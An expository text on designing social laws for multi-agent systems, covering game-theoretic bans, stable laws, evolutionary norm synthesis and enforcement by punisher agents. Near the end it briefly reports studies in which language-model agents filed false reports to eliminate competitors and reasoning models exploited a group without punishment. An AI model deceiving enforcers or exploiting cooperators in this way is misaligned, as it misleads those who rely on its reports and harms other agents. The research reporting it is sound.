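Banning one hunter from hunting hares is enough to force the stag hunt. If the law bans the first hunter, the second can count on help with the stag and prefers a payoff of 2 from hunting it to 1 from hunting hares, so the stag hunt is the only equilibrium. Maximin hunters also reach it, although without a law they would both choose hares. Banning only the second hunter would work equally well, so there is no longer one least law that every successful law must contain.

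Bans can also create equilibria that the designer does not want. In Zhang's game, forbidding player 1 to play 1 created an equilibrium in which player 1 plays 0 and player 2 plays 1, for a total payoff of 102. Both playing 2, for a total of 4, is still an equilibrium. The designer could remove it by also forbidding player 2 to play 2, but this creates another equilibrium, in which player 1 plays 2, player 2 plays 1, and both get 0. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the law now forbids player 2 to switch to 2, which would have given player 2 a payoff of 1.

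If the designer instead forbids player 1 to play 2, player 1 can only play 0, and player 2 gets 102 by playing either 1 or 2. Every equilibrium then has a total of 102, though player 1 gets nothing. Both laws contain the same number of bans and make the target an equilibrium, but only the second rules out the bad equilibria. A designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the agents will play has to judge each law by its worst equilibrium.

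## What changes when agents act in turn or hold private information?

When agents act in turn and see each other's moves, they can often work out in advance how play will go, which makes a law's effects easier to predict. Tennenholtz set his 1999 question in games that unfold over time, and he presented the work as a complement to mechanism design and to earlier research on artificial social systems. Some of his games have incomplete information, meaning agents do not know all of one another's payoffs, which makes a law's effects harder to predict and limits what the law can refer to.

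### Reasoning from the end

The standard way to predict play is backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo specified in 1913. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the analyst starts at the last decision points in the game tree and picks the action at each that gives the mover the highest payoff. The analyst then holds those choices fixed, moves back one step and repeats the comparison until reaching the first move.

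When A reached the doorway first and B was watching, this reasoning led A to push on and B to slow down. Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out the opposite outcome. If B's strategy is to push on whatever A does, A does best to slow down, which brings 1 instead of 0, and B gets 3 and has no reason to change. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on an empty threat, because B would lose by carrying out its plan if A did push on. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every decision point onwards, including the points that the agents never reach. The tutorial also notes that people often do not play such equilibria, so the predictions below probably suit programs written to maximise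 a payoff better than they suit human drivers or shopkeepers.

Agents may also act simultaneously partway through a game. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) solves such games by taking a self-contained part that contains no smaller one, replacing it with the payoffs of one of its Nash equilibria, and repeating. Suppose A can take a detour worth 1.8 to it before reaching the doorway, where both robots would act at once. If A expects the equilibrium in which each robot tosses a coin, the doorway is worth 1.5 on average and A takes the detour. A law that forbids either robot to push on makes the doorway worth 2, so A goes there. But if A expected the equilibrium in which it pushes on and B slows down, it would have gone to the doorway without any law. Uncertainty about which equilibrium the agents will play at the doorway therefore makes A's earlier choice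 uncertain too.

### What a ban can refer to

When agents act in turn, the designer can ban an agent's action at a particular decision point, rather than throughout the game as in a one-shot game. If B sees what A has done, the designer can forbid B to push on after A has pushed on but allow it after A has slowed down. The doorway tree has three decision points, one for A and two for B. At each, the designer can permit pushing on, slowing down, or both, which gives 27 possible laws, compared with nine in the one-shot game.

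If B cannot see A's move, B's two decision points form one information set, a group of points that an agent cannot tell apart. A ban must then cover the whole set, which leaves the designer with nine laws again. Even a robot that can normally observe the state may be unable to do so when a sensor fails. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, point out that an agent without access to the state may break the law, and that the designer can then no longer guarantee the result.

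They also describe a law that works on most branches of a tree and fails on one. The law lets a vehicle enter a junction only if the crossing road is free. This prevents accidents, but two vehicles that arrive together on different roads may each wait forever for the other to leave. Making vehicles cross one at a time in a fixed rotation removes the deadlock.

The extra laws can help a designer with authority over only some of the agents. With simultaneous moves, the designer who controlled only B's firm could not get both robots to slow down. When the robots act in turn, he can do so by requiring B to copy A's move. A then gets 0 by pushing on and 2 by slowing down, so it slows down and each robot gets 2, although the law does not restrict A.

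This law consists of two bans. B may not slow down after A has pushed on, and B may not push on after A has slowed down. The first ban makes B's otherwise empty threat to push on credible, because B will obey the law. It is also dangerous, because if A's brakes failed, B would be required to drive into A. A designer who must leave B free to avoid a crash cannot impose this ban, and without it A pushes on as before.

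### The bans that a plan requires

In one-shot games, the designer needed to ban exactly the profitable deviations from the target. A similar condition holds in a game tree where everyone sees every move, provided that the designer first writes a complete plan that names one action at every decision point, including those that play will not reach. An action is tempting if the agent who moves at that point would gain by taking it once, with everyone following the plan afterwards. The plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if the law bans every tempting action.

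If a tempting action remains, the agent who can take it gains by doing so, and the plan fails. If none remains, no agent can gain by departing from the plan once, or by departing several times. An agent that departs several times gains nothing extra from its last departure, so it would do at least as well to return to the plan at that point. The departure before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each one back to the first.

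Different plans can lead to the same outcome but need different bans. Suppose the designer wants both robots to slow down. If the plan is for B to copy A, both tempting actions belong to B, so the law only has to restrict B. If the plan is for B to slow down whatever A does, B is tempted to push on after A slows down, and A is tempted to push on too, so the law must restrict both robots. Each plan needs two bans. Which plan the designer can use depends on whom he has authority over and on whether he may order a crash, as the first plan does if A pushes on.

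### Banning a later betrayal

The trust game shows how banning one of the second player's moves can change the first player's choice. In the version in *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017), player A can choose 40, which ends the game with 40 for A and nothing for B. If A chooses 100 instead, B either shares it, leaving 50 for each, or steals all of it.

B would steal, since 100 is more than 50. A foresees this and takes the 40. B gains nothing from being able to steal, because A never gives it the chance. If the designer bans stealing, B can only share, so A compares 50 with 40 and chooses the 100. A gains 10 from the law, and B, the player it restricts, gains 50. Someone who recorded only the players' actions would have seen no theft before the law and might have thought the ban pointless.

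The choice of ban affects how much each player gets. Suppose the designer has no authority over B and instead forbids A to take the 40. A then has to choose 100, and B steals it. The total rises from 40 to 100, as it does under the ban on stealing, but A ends with nothing. A designer who wants each player to get at least 40 has to ban stealing.

That ban also works if A is a maximin agent. Without the ban, A's worst case is 0 if it chooses 100 and 40 if it stops. With the ban, its worst case if it chooses 100 is 50. But A has to believe that B will obey, because A commits before B acts. If A thought there was more than a one in five chance that B would steal anyway, it would expect less than 40 from choosing 100 and would stop instead.

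### Banning a response that never happens

In Reinhard Selten's chain store story, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a local shopkeeper decides whether to open a rival shop. If he does, the chain store can cooperate and share the market, or respond aggressively, which hurts both of them. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Shopkeeper | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper stays out | 1 | 6 |
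| He enters and the store shares the market | 2 | 3 |
| He enters and the store starts a price war | 0 | 1 |

Once the shopkeeper has entered, the store does better by sharing than by fighting, so he enters and gets 2, and the store gets 3. If the law forbids the store to share, he expects a price war and stays out. Losing the option to share raises the store's payoff from 3 to 6 without a fight, so the store would benefit from lobbying for such a law.

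The test for one-shot games would not show that this ban is needed. Suppose the designer wants the shopkeeper to stay out and the store to fight if he enters. The shopkeeper would lose by entering, and the store cannot gain by changing a response it never makes, so this target is a Nash equilibrium without any law. In the game tree, however, sharing is a tempting action at the store's decision point, and the law must remove it to make the threat to fight credible.

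A designer who wants more competition would forbid the price war instead. No price war would take place even without this law, but the law can still affect whether the shopkeeper enters the market. If he believed the store's threat to fight, the ban leads him to enter. If he had worked backward from the end of the game, the ban changes nothing, because he already knew that the store would not fight.

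The shopkeeper might have good reason to believe the threat. Selten's store has branches in 20 towns and one potential rival in each, and the rivals decide in turn whether to enter. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market with an entrant. A price war in the nineteenth town would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town. Yet a store that fought its first few rivals might well frighten off the rest, which is why the example is known as the chain store paradox. Where such a reputation matters, a law against price wars could do more than backward induction predicts.

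### Fewest bans in a zero-sum tree

In a zero-sum game tree where both players see every move, backward induction gives a single value, and maximin agents reach it too. The designer therefore does not need to know whether the agents reason by backward induction or maximin. The designer may still want to change the value, and can find the fewest bans needed by working up from the bottom of the tree.

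Suppose a contractor offers a client one of three contracts. The price is the contractor's gain and the client's loss. Contract a has a fixed price of 8. Contract b lets the client choose between prices of 6 and 3, and contract c between 5 and 9. The client would pay 3 under b and 5 under c, so the contractor offers a, and the value of the game is 8.

A regulator wants to bring the price down to some target t or less by restricting the contractor. (Restricting the client could only raise it. Without the option of paying 5 under c, for example, the client would have to pay 9, and the contractor would offer c.) For each point x in the tree, let K(x) be the fewest bans at or below x that bring the value there down to t or less, with K(x) infinite if no bans can do it. The regulator fills in these numbers as follows:

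- At an end point, K is 0 if the price there is at most t, and infinite otherwise.
- Where the client moves, K is the smallest K among the points that the client can move to, because one cheap option is enough.
- Where the contractor moves, every option left open must be cheap enough. The regulator chooses one option to keep and counts its K. For each other option he counts its K or 1, whichever is smaller, since he can ban the option outright. If an option is protected, he has to count its K. He makes this calculation for each option he might keep, and takes the lowest total.

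With t = 5, K is infinite for a and 0 for b and c, so the regulator bans only a, and the price falls from 8 to 5. With t = 3, K is also infinite for c, so the regulator bans a and c, and the contractor has to offer b at a price of 3. No law brings the price below 3, because the contractor must be allowed to offer something and b is the cheapest contract for the client.

If the contractor has a right to offer a, no ban on the other contracts helps, because a remains available at 8. But the regulator may still be able to restrict the choices that follow a protected option. Suppose that a instead lets the contractor set the price later, at either 8 or 4. The regulator can leave a open and forbid the price of 8 within it. Contract a is then worth 4 and c is worth 5, so the price falls to 5 with one ban, as before. A second ban, on c, lowers it to 4, but the regulator can no longer lower it to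 3.

The procedure visits each point of the tree once for a given target. It works because a ban in one branch has no effect in any other, so the regulator can add up the branches' costs. If the contractor cannot tell two decision points apart, or if a rule has to apply wherever a certain action is available, one ban may lower the value in several branches at once. Adding up the branches' costs would then count that ban more than once.

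### When agents do not know each other's payoffs

Game theorists model private information by adding a chance move at the start of the game tree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a move by an imaginary player, Nature, which chooses an agent's type, meaning its payoffs. The other agents know how likely each type is, but not which one the agent has.

In the entry game, suppose that some chain stores are aggressive and get 4 from a price war instead of 1, so they would rather fight than share the market for 3. If the shopkeeper thinks that six stores in ten are of this type, he gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average by entering, which is less than the 1 he gets by staying out. So he stays out, and no price war happens. A law against price wars now changes the outcome, even though everyone reasons backward correctly from the end of the game. Both types have to share under the law,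 so the store's type no longer matters, and the shopkeeper enters and gets 2.

A law is harder to design when different types of agent should act differently. On a hypothetical road, a tenth of the drivers are urgent, and only the drivers themselves know whether they are urgent. Speeding is worth 20 to an urgent driver and 2 to any other driver, and each driver who speeds causes the others a total harm of 5. Without a law, everyone speeds, and the average payoff is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −1.2. Banning speeding raises the average to 0.

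If everyone could see who was urgent, the law could let only those drivers speed. Each would add 20 − 5 = 15 to the total, for an average of 1.5. The result would be the same if urgency were private but drivers obeyed the rule even though nobody could check. If the law can refer only to public facts, the designer could ask urgent drivers to declare themselves, perhaps with a flashing light. But since using the light has no downside, every other driver would switch it on too and gain 2, and the average would return to −1.2.

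Now suppose the law allows a driver to speed only after a stop that loses the driver time worth 3. An urgent driver gains 20 − 3 = 17 by stopping and then speeding. Any other driver would get 2 − 3 = −1 and so does better by driving slowly without stopping. Only the urgent drivers therefore speed, and the average payoff is 0.1 × (20 − 3 − 5) = 1.2. The table gives the payoff to each kind of driver, with the harm spread evenly over everyone on the road.

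| Law | Urgent driver | Other driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 15 | −3 | −1.2 |
| Nobody may speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only visibly urgent drivers may speed | 19.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Anyone may speed after the stop | 16.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

The stop separates the two types because urgent drivers gain more from speeding than they lose by stopping, while non-urgent drivers gain less. The law removes only the option of speeding without a stop, and does not mention urgency. Others can see whether a driver has stopped. Both types are better off than without a law, although non-urgent drivers would slightly prefer a complete ban on speeding.

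The designer has to set the cost of the stop carefully. Any cost between 2 and 20 separates the drivers and gives an average of (15 − cost)/10. The average is close to 1.3 when the cost is just above 2, but at 15 the rule is no better than a ban, and at 18 the average is −0.3. If the stop costs only 1, everybody stops and then speeds, and the average is −2.2, which is worse than having no law.

Sometimes no stop is worth requiring. Suppose speeding were worth 8 to urgent drivers and 4 to the others. It would still be best for only urgent drivers to speed, and the average payoff would be 0.3 if everyone could see who they were. But to deter the others, a stop would have to reduce a driver's payoff by more than 4. An urgent driver would then gain less than 4 by speeding and do 5 worth of harm, so a complete ban is better. In general, a stop of this kind can improve on a ban only if the difference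 in what speeding is worth to the two types exceeds the harm speeding does.

Part of the loss comes from the stop, because the time urgent drivers spend on it benefits nobody. A fee of 3 would deter the same drivers, but someone else would receive the money. Payments can also elicit private information in more complex ways. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), for example, treats the choice of a social law as an auction.

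A stop is also a poor test of urgency, because waiting may hurt the people in the greatest hurry most. If stopping reduced an urgent driver's payoff by 25 and the others' by 3, nobody would speed, and the rule would amount to a ban. If it reduced the others' payoff by only 1, they would all stop and speed while the urgent drivers went slowly, and the average payoff would be 0.9 × (2 − 1 − 5) = −3.6, three times the loss without any law.

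## When will agents keep a law that nobody enforces?

So far the agents have obeyed whatever law the designer chose. Suppose now that they obey only when it suits them, and that breaking the law carries no penalty. At the doorway, the law that forbids either robot to push on gives each of them 2, but a robot that expects the other to slow down can get 3 by pushing on, so neither has a reason to keep the law. A law that gives A priority can hold without enforcement, because A pushing on while B slows down is a Nash equilibrium. The designer can introduce this law without authority over either firm, but he has to announce it, and each robot has to expect the other to follow it.

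The drawback is that B gets only 1. A designer who wants each robot to get at least 2 at the doorway needs a way to punish violations.

### Useful, quasi-stable and stable laws

In 1998, Tennenholtz worked out which laws maximin agents would keep without enforcement. He considers two agents and a minimum payoff t that the designer wants for each. The guarantee of an action is the lowest payoff it can bring if the other agent obeys the law. For agent 1, with payoff u<sub>1</sub>, the guarantee of action a is the minimum of u<sub>1</sub>(a, b) over all b in A′<sub>2</sub>, the actions the law allows agent 2.

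- A law is useful, as before, if each agent has a permitted action with a guarantee of at least t.
- A useful law is quasi-stable if no forbidden action has a higher guarantee than the agent's best permitted action.
- A quasi-stable law is stable if all of an agent's permitted actions have the same guarantee.

Under a convention, each agent has only one permitted action, so its guaranteed payoff is the payoff it gets. A stable convention is therefore a Nash equilibrium without randomisation in which both agents get at least t.

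Rock-paper-scissors shows why the last definition is needed. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the designer wants each player to be sure of at least a draw, so t = 0. If the law forbids both players to choose scissors, paper guarantees 0, because it beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors would guarantee only −1, because the other player might choose rock, so the law is quasi-stable. But rock also guarantees only −1, because it loses to paper, so no maximin player would choose it. A player who realises that the other will always choose paper can therefore win every time by breaking the law and choosing scissors. The last definition excludes such laws by requiring all allowed actions to guarantee the same payoff.

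### Who reasons by worst cases?

These definitions suit agents like the contractor's robot, which gains nothing from a gamble that pays off on average but may leave promised tasks unfinished. A maximin agent also needs to know only its own payoffs and which actions the law allows the other agent, not what the other agent wants.

A critic could object that the number of completed tasks is not a utility in the economist's sense, and that rational agents maximise expected utility. Tennenholtz replies that a utility is a number that theorists assign to an agent based on its choices. Leonard Savage gave conditions under which an agent's choices look as if it were maximising expected utility, and Tennenholtz and Ronen Brafman later gave conditions under which an agent's choices look like maximin. The later result answers the charge that maximin is incoherent, but it doesn't show that any particular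 robot or person chooses that way. An agent that weighs outcomes by their probability may well break a law that a maximin agent would keep.

### Permitting two actions instead of one

Tennenholtz's central result is that leaving agents several actions to choose from can determine whether they keep a law, since some games have a stable social law but no stable convention. The extra actions aren't needed to guarantee each agent t. If a law guarantees t, some convention does too, because the designer can tell each agent to use the action that carries the guarantee.

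An invented game with four actions illustrates this. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Every other pairing is a draw, including A against C and B against D. A win is again worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the designer wants to guarantee each agent at least 0.

No convention is stable here. If it prescribes a draw, either agent can win by switching to the action that beats the other's. If it prescribes a win for one agent, the other gets −1, which is below the minimum. Suppose instead that the law permits both agents to play A and C and forbids B and D. The table gives an agent's payoff from each action when the other agent obeys.

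| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays C | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (permitted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (forbidden) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C (permitted) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (forbidden) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that breaks the law by playing B will beat C but lose to A, and it doesn't know which of the two it will meet. If it plays D instead, it will beat A but lose to C. The law is stable, and it raises the payoff each agent can guarantee itself from −1 to 0.

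Tennenholtz explains the effect with two investors who each have four options. If a law assigns each of them one option, an investor may see how to profit at the other's expense. If the law only rules out two of the options, an investor tempted by a forbidden option can't tell whether it would be profitable.

The deterrent works only while each agent is uncertain which permitted action the other will choose. If one agent always plays A out of habit and the other notices, the other can safely switch to D. Tennenholtz assumes that an agent's choice between permitted actions depends on circumstances that change from time to time and that the designer and the other agent may not know.

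Agents that maximise their average payoff are harder to deter. In the four-action game, such an agent keeps the law only if it thinks A and C equally likely. If it expects the other agent to play A six times in ten, D yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, compared with 0 for obeying. If a win were worth 10 instead of 1, the agent's average payoffs from B and D would add up to 9 whatever odds it put on A and C, so at least one of them would be 4.5 or more. It would therefore break the law, whereas a maximin agent would still keep it, because its worst case from B or D would still be −1.

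Tennenholtz suggested that the actions a stable law permits might be the ones that agents randomise between in some Nash equilibrium, but he could neither prove nor disprove it. The suggestion holds in the four-action game when a win is worth 1, because each agent playing A half the time and C the other half is an equilibrium. It fails when a win is worth 10, provided that the same numbers can describe both kinds of agent. Tennenholtz doubts that they can, because what a payoff means depends on how the agent chooses.

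The result does carry over to agents that minimise their largest possible regret. Regret is the gap between the payoff an agent gets and the most it could have got against the other's action. With a win worth 1, an agent that plays A or C always has a regret of 1, while one that plays B or D may have a regret of 2, so these agents obey the law. Tennenholtz finds the same two values in his own game.

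### Games without a stable law

Rock-paper-scissors has no stable law if each player must be sure of at least a draw. If the law leaves player 2 all three actions, player 1 cannot guarantee a draw, so the law isn't useful. If it leaves player 2 two actions, exactly one action guarantees player 1 a draw, and a stable law must permit player 1 only that action. If it leaves player 2 one action, a stable law must permit player 1 only the action that beats it. A stable law would therefore permit player 1 a single action and, by the same argument, player 2 a single action. But whichever two actions these are, at least one player would gain by switching.

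The law that bans nothing leaves the game unchanged, but it is stable if the designer accepts a guarantee of −1, because every action guarantees exactly −1.

In other games, even lowering the minimum does not help. Tennenholtz proves this with a game in which each agent has two actions. The guard and the intruder are another example if the doors differ in value. Suppose the guard gets 1 for catching the intruder, −2 if the intruder gets through the first door, and −1 if he gets through the second. The intruder's payoffs are the negatives of the guard's. If the law bans nothing, the guard's two actions have unequal guarantees, −1 for watching the first door and −2 for watching the second. If the law leaves either agent only one door, the other has a single best reply, which a stable law must prescribe. Each agent then has one prescribed door. If these are different doors, the guard wants to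 switch, and if they are the same door, the intruder does.

### A test for stability

Tennenholtz also translates stability into the language of graphs. He does this for symmetric games, in which both agents have the same actions and a payoff depends on the actions alone, not on who takes them. The law must forbid the same actions to both agents and guarantee exactly t. Each action is a point, and arrows between the points record how one action does against another. A stable law exists if and only if some set of actions meets three conditions:

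- Every action in the set brings at least t against every action in the set, including itself. In graph terms, the set is a clique.
- Every action outside the set brings less than t against some action in it, which makes it a dominating set.
- Every action in the set brings exactly t against some action in it, so no point is isolated.

The designer permits the actions in the set and forbids the rest. The second condition is slightly stricter than the definition of stability, which allows a forbidden action to guarantee t but no more.

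The test becomes simpler in games where two identical actions draw and one agent gains exactly when the other loses. With t = 0, the designer can draw a graph with an arrow from each action to every action that beats it. Tennenholtz proves that a stable law then exists if the graph has either of two features. One is a sink, an action with no outgoing arrows. No other action beats it, so the designer can prescribe it to both agents.

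The other is that the graph is two-colourable, meaning that the designer can colour every action red or blue so that no action beats another of its own colour. If there is no sink, the designer forbids the red actions. The blue actions draw with one another. Each red action loses to some action, which must be blue, so playing red risks a loss. In the four-action game, A and C can be blue and B and D red, but rock-paper-scissors would need three colours.

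A game can lack both features and still have a stable law. Suppose five actions form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, C beating D, D beating E, and E beating A, while all other pairs draw. Two colours are not enough, and every action loses to another. Yet a law that permits only A and C fits the definition of stability. B loses to A, D loses to C, and E beats A but only draws with C, so E guarantees no more than obeying does. It does give an agent a chance to win at no risk, though, so the law would be fragile in practice, and it fails the stricter condition in the graph test. (Finding a suitable set in a large game can take a very long time, which is a separate problem.)

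### Letting norms compete

The designer has to know the game to apply any of these tests. A designer of traffic rules may not know all the situations in which cars will obstruct each other, and the payoff from stopping may depend on whether the car behind stops too. Researchers have therefore also studied rules that spread because agents benefit from following them. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) models how such rules can emerge as conventions in a setting that involves chance. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2018) extends this approach from a single known game to many connected games that the designer has not listed in advance.

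The method comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations where strategies that earn more than average become more common. These strategies spread through reproduction among animals and can spread through imitation among programs or people. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no agent can do better by switching to another.

The designer supplies a simulation, a way to recognise conflicts such as collisions, and the agents' rewards. When two cars collide, the program records what each driver could see and do one step earlier. It then creates a norm for every way of forbidding the actions that caused the collision. If both cars drove forward into a junction, there are four norms: forbid neither car from going forward, only the car from the left, only the car from the right, or both. Each norm goes to a quarter of the cars. After a round of simulated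 traffic, the program scores each norm by how well it served the cars that had it, and norms that did better than average get a larger share of the cars in the next round. In one worked example, half the cars are free to go and half give way to the left. Giving way scores 0.528 and being free to go scores 0.25, so the share of cars that give way rises to 68%.

Morales and colleagues tested the method on two crossing roads in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A car sees only the cells to its left and right and two cells ahead. At each step it can go forward one cell, accelerate and move two, or stop. It gets a reward of 1 for going forward safely, 0.7 for stopping, 0.35 for accelerating and 0 for a collision. In 1,000 runs, the cars took 54 rounds of 200 steps on average to settle on one norm for each situation. The program found 89 situations, which fall into four types.

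| Situation | Number | Norm that took over |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars are about to cross paths | 17 | Give way to the right in 49% of cases, to the left in 51% |
| A car follows one that may have to stop | 25 | The car behind may not go forward |
| Two cars meet at a blocked junction | 7 | Neither may go forward |
| A car faces a queue or a wreck | 40 | The car may not go forward |

One would expect an even split between left and right from a convention. Suppose everyone gives way to the right, and a car is equally often on either side. It gets 0.7 when it stops and 1 when it goes, an average of 0.85. A car that gave way to the left instead would collide in one position and stop needlessly in the other, for an average of 0.35. It would average 0.5 if it never gave way and 0.7 if it always stopped. Giving way to the left is better only when more than half of the other cars do it.

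Morales and colleagues tested stability in 100 runs, each starting with 100 cars that all followed the same set of norms. In each of 400 rounds, they picked ten cars at random and replaced a tenth of each car's norms with random alternatives. The original set prevailed in every run. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their formula for a norm's success multiplies its rewards by the norm's own share of the population, whereas the standard theory weights rewards only by the shares of the strategies that the norm meets. If the software follows the printed formula, a norm held by one car in a hundred could spread only if its rewards were about a hundred times as high as the established norm's. The comparison of 0.85 with the alternatives is better evidence that giving way to one side is stable.

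The norms also depend on one another. Giving way at the junction is safe only if the car behind stops too. In a second experiment, drivers became impatient before they reached the junction and preferred accelerating to stopping. Norms that let following cars drive on took over in every run, so a car that stopped at the junction risked being hit from behind. The norm that took over at the junction therefore required one of the two cars to accelerate and cross first. A designer who had worked out the junction rule separately would have told that car to stop.

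In further runs, Morales and colleagues kept the original order of preference and varied the reward for stopping from 0 to 1. When stopping was worth no more than a collision, the cars settled on norms without any prohibitions and avoided no collisions. With a reward of 0.7 or 0.8, they avoided up to 93% of collisions. The rest occurred because following cars in some runs settled on a norm that let them drive on. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which following cars always stopped although the rewards were the same as in the 0.7 case. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, explains that a driver might risk driving on because the car in front does not always stop, so driving on sometimes saves time.

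When the cars were rewarded as much for stopping safely as for going forward, they adopted norms that forbade both drivers from entering the junction, so they avoided every collision but stood still indefinitely. The method finds norms that fit the agents' rewards, whether or not the result is what the designer wants. Morales and colleagues planned to add sanctions so that drivers who don't mind colliding would still drive safely.

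## What does it take to enforce a law on agents that would break it?

If either robot would gain by pushing on at the doorway, a designer who wants both to slow down has to make pushing on unprofitable. He may be able to do this without inspectors or fines if he controls some of the agents.

*On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse where robots from several firms share tools, and the law requires each robot to put a tool back after using it. This works until a new programmer, whose bosses want better results, writes a program that ignores the rule. His robot saves time, but the others fail in their tasks because they cannot find the tools. The designer cannot change that program, but he can program his own robots to punish offenders. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a system partially controlled if the designer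 controls only some of its agents.

### How many punishers does the law need?

In their model, randomly paired agents play the same two-player game repeatedly. The law prescribes a pair of actions with the highest total payoff. Some of the designer's agents simply obey it. The others, the punishers, also obey until they see or hear that an agent has broken the law. From then on, they play whatever keeps that agent's payoff lowest. Everyone knows this in advance, and nobody can change it.

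Let C be the average payoff from complying, G an offender's payoff when it meets an obedient agent, and P its payoff when it meets a punisher. If punishers make up a share p of the agents it may meet, an offender gets (1 − p)G + pP on average. This is no more than C if

p ≥ (G − C) / (G − P).

If G is 5, C is 3 and P is 1, the share is 2/4, or one half. At exactly one half, an agent gets the same whether it complies or not. Brafman and Tennenholtz require offenders to lose, so with 100 other agents the designer needs 51 punishers. (What an offender gains before the punishers find out does not matter here, because the game has no end.)

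Their own example is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get −5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets −10. If the law requires cooperation and punishers respond to offenders by defecting, the punishers' share must exceed (10 − 2)/(10 + 5) = 8/15, or about 53%.

A harsher punishment would reduce the number of punishers needed, but the game limits how harsh it can be. To find the limit, the designer solves a zero-sum game in which the punisher's payoff is the negative of the offender's. The punisher's equilibrium strategy in that game holds the offender to the lowest payoff anyone can force on it.

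The number of punishers needed also depends on the law. Suppose two cooperators get 0 each instead of 2. The total payoff is then 0 whether both agents cooperate or only one does, so a law requiring either outcome is equally efficient. If both must cooperate, an offender can get 10 from an obedient agent, and more than two thirds of the agents must be punishers. The law could instead tell the agent in one role to defect and the agent in the other to cooperate. Each agent takes both roles equally often, so it still averages 0 if everyone obeys. An agent then gains from breaking the law only when told to cooperate, and doing so raises its payoff only from −10 to −5. An offender averages 2.5 against obedient agents, so only slightly more than one third of the agents must be punishers.

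### When punishment fails, and what it costs

Punishment works only if P, the payoff an offender can secure against punishers, is below C, the payoff it would get by complying. Otherwise, no number of punishers will deter it. In this model, punishment never works in zero-sum games. Each agent plays both sides equally often, so a law that everyone obeys gives it an average of 0. By the minimax theorem, it can guarantee itself the same average whatever the punishers do.

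Punishers must also recognise offenders. If they recognise only half the offenders and treat the rest as law-abiding, the designer needs twice as many punishers. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, every agent would have to be a punisher. Punishers that rely on other agents' reports can be misled. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that some agents built on language models filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

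The formula applies to agents that maximise their average payoff. A maximin agent is easier to deter. Its worst case is meeting a punisher every time, so one punisher is enough if P is below C. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that each offender acts alone. Offenders that work as a team may be harder to deter.

If the threat deters everyone from breaking the law, the punishers never have to carry it out. Their only disadvantage is then a more complicated program, which must detect offences and change its behaviour in response. If the threat fails, punishing may hurt the punisher too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a punisher gets −5 instead of the usual 2, although cooperating with a defector would give it −10. At the doorway, the punishment is a crash, so the threat is credible only if the designer has programmed his robot to carry it out.

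Agents that can choose whether to enforce a rule may leave others to do it and pay for it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which language-model agents choose each round between a group whose members can pay to punish one another and a group without punishment. *PAVE* (2026) reports that, in an experiment of this kind, models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while agents running on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

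A threat also has no effect on an agent that doesn't know about it. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore studied agents that learn from their payoffs by trial and error. They paired each learner with a teacher that played tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last action. They predicted success by comparing what the learner would get over two rounds from cooperating and from defecting. Almost all learners cooperated less than 20% of the time when the comparison favoured defecting, and most cooperated more than 65% of the time when it favoured cooperating by a wide margin.

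### Compliance as a game

When the population includes punishers, obeying becomes a strategic choice. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007) examine this choice in *Normative System Games* for a system that moves from state to state as agents act. A law forbids some moves. Each agent has a ranked list of goals, and its payoff is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees. Before entering the system, each agent chooses either to obey all the restrictions on it or to ignore them all.

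Universal compliance with a law is an equilibrium if no agent could secure a goal it ranks higher by ignoring its own restrictions while the others kept theirs. Ågotnes and colleagues call a law with this property a Nash implementation, provided that it forbids something. Like the stable laws discussed earlier, such a law needs no enforcement.

In their example, two agents share a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over, and each agent wants it as often and for as long as possible. Without a law, each agent reaches its fourth goal, always having some chance of getting the resource later. A law that forbids either agent to keep the resource makes it change hands at every step. Each agent is then certain to get it again and again, which is its sixth goal. The table shows how many ranks each agent gains over having no law, with agent 1 listed first.

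| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 ignores the law |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 ignores the law** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer the law to no law, but either can raise its gain from 2 to 3 by ignoring it while the other complies. The law is therefore not a Nash implementation. The other three cells are all equilibria, and in each at least one agent ignores the law.

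A law that forbids only agent 1 to keep the resource qualifies. Agent 2 gains 3 and has no restriction to ignore. Agent 1 gains 0 whether or not it complies, so the law is fragile: agent 1 has no reason to break it, but no reason to obey it either. These figures are ranks rather than amounts, so the designer cannot use them to work out how many punishers he would need.

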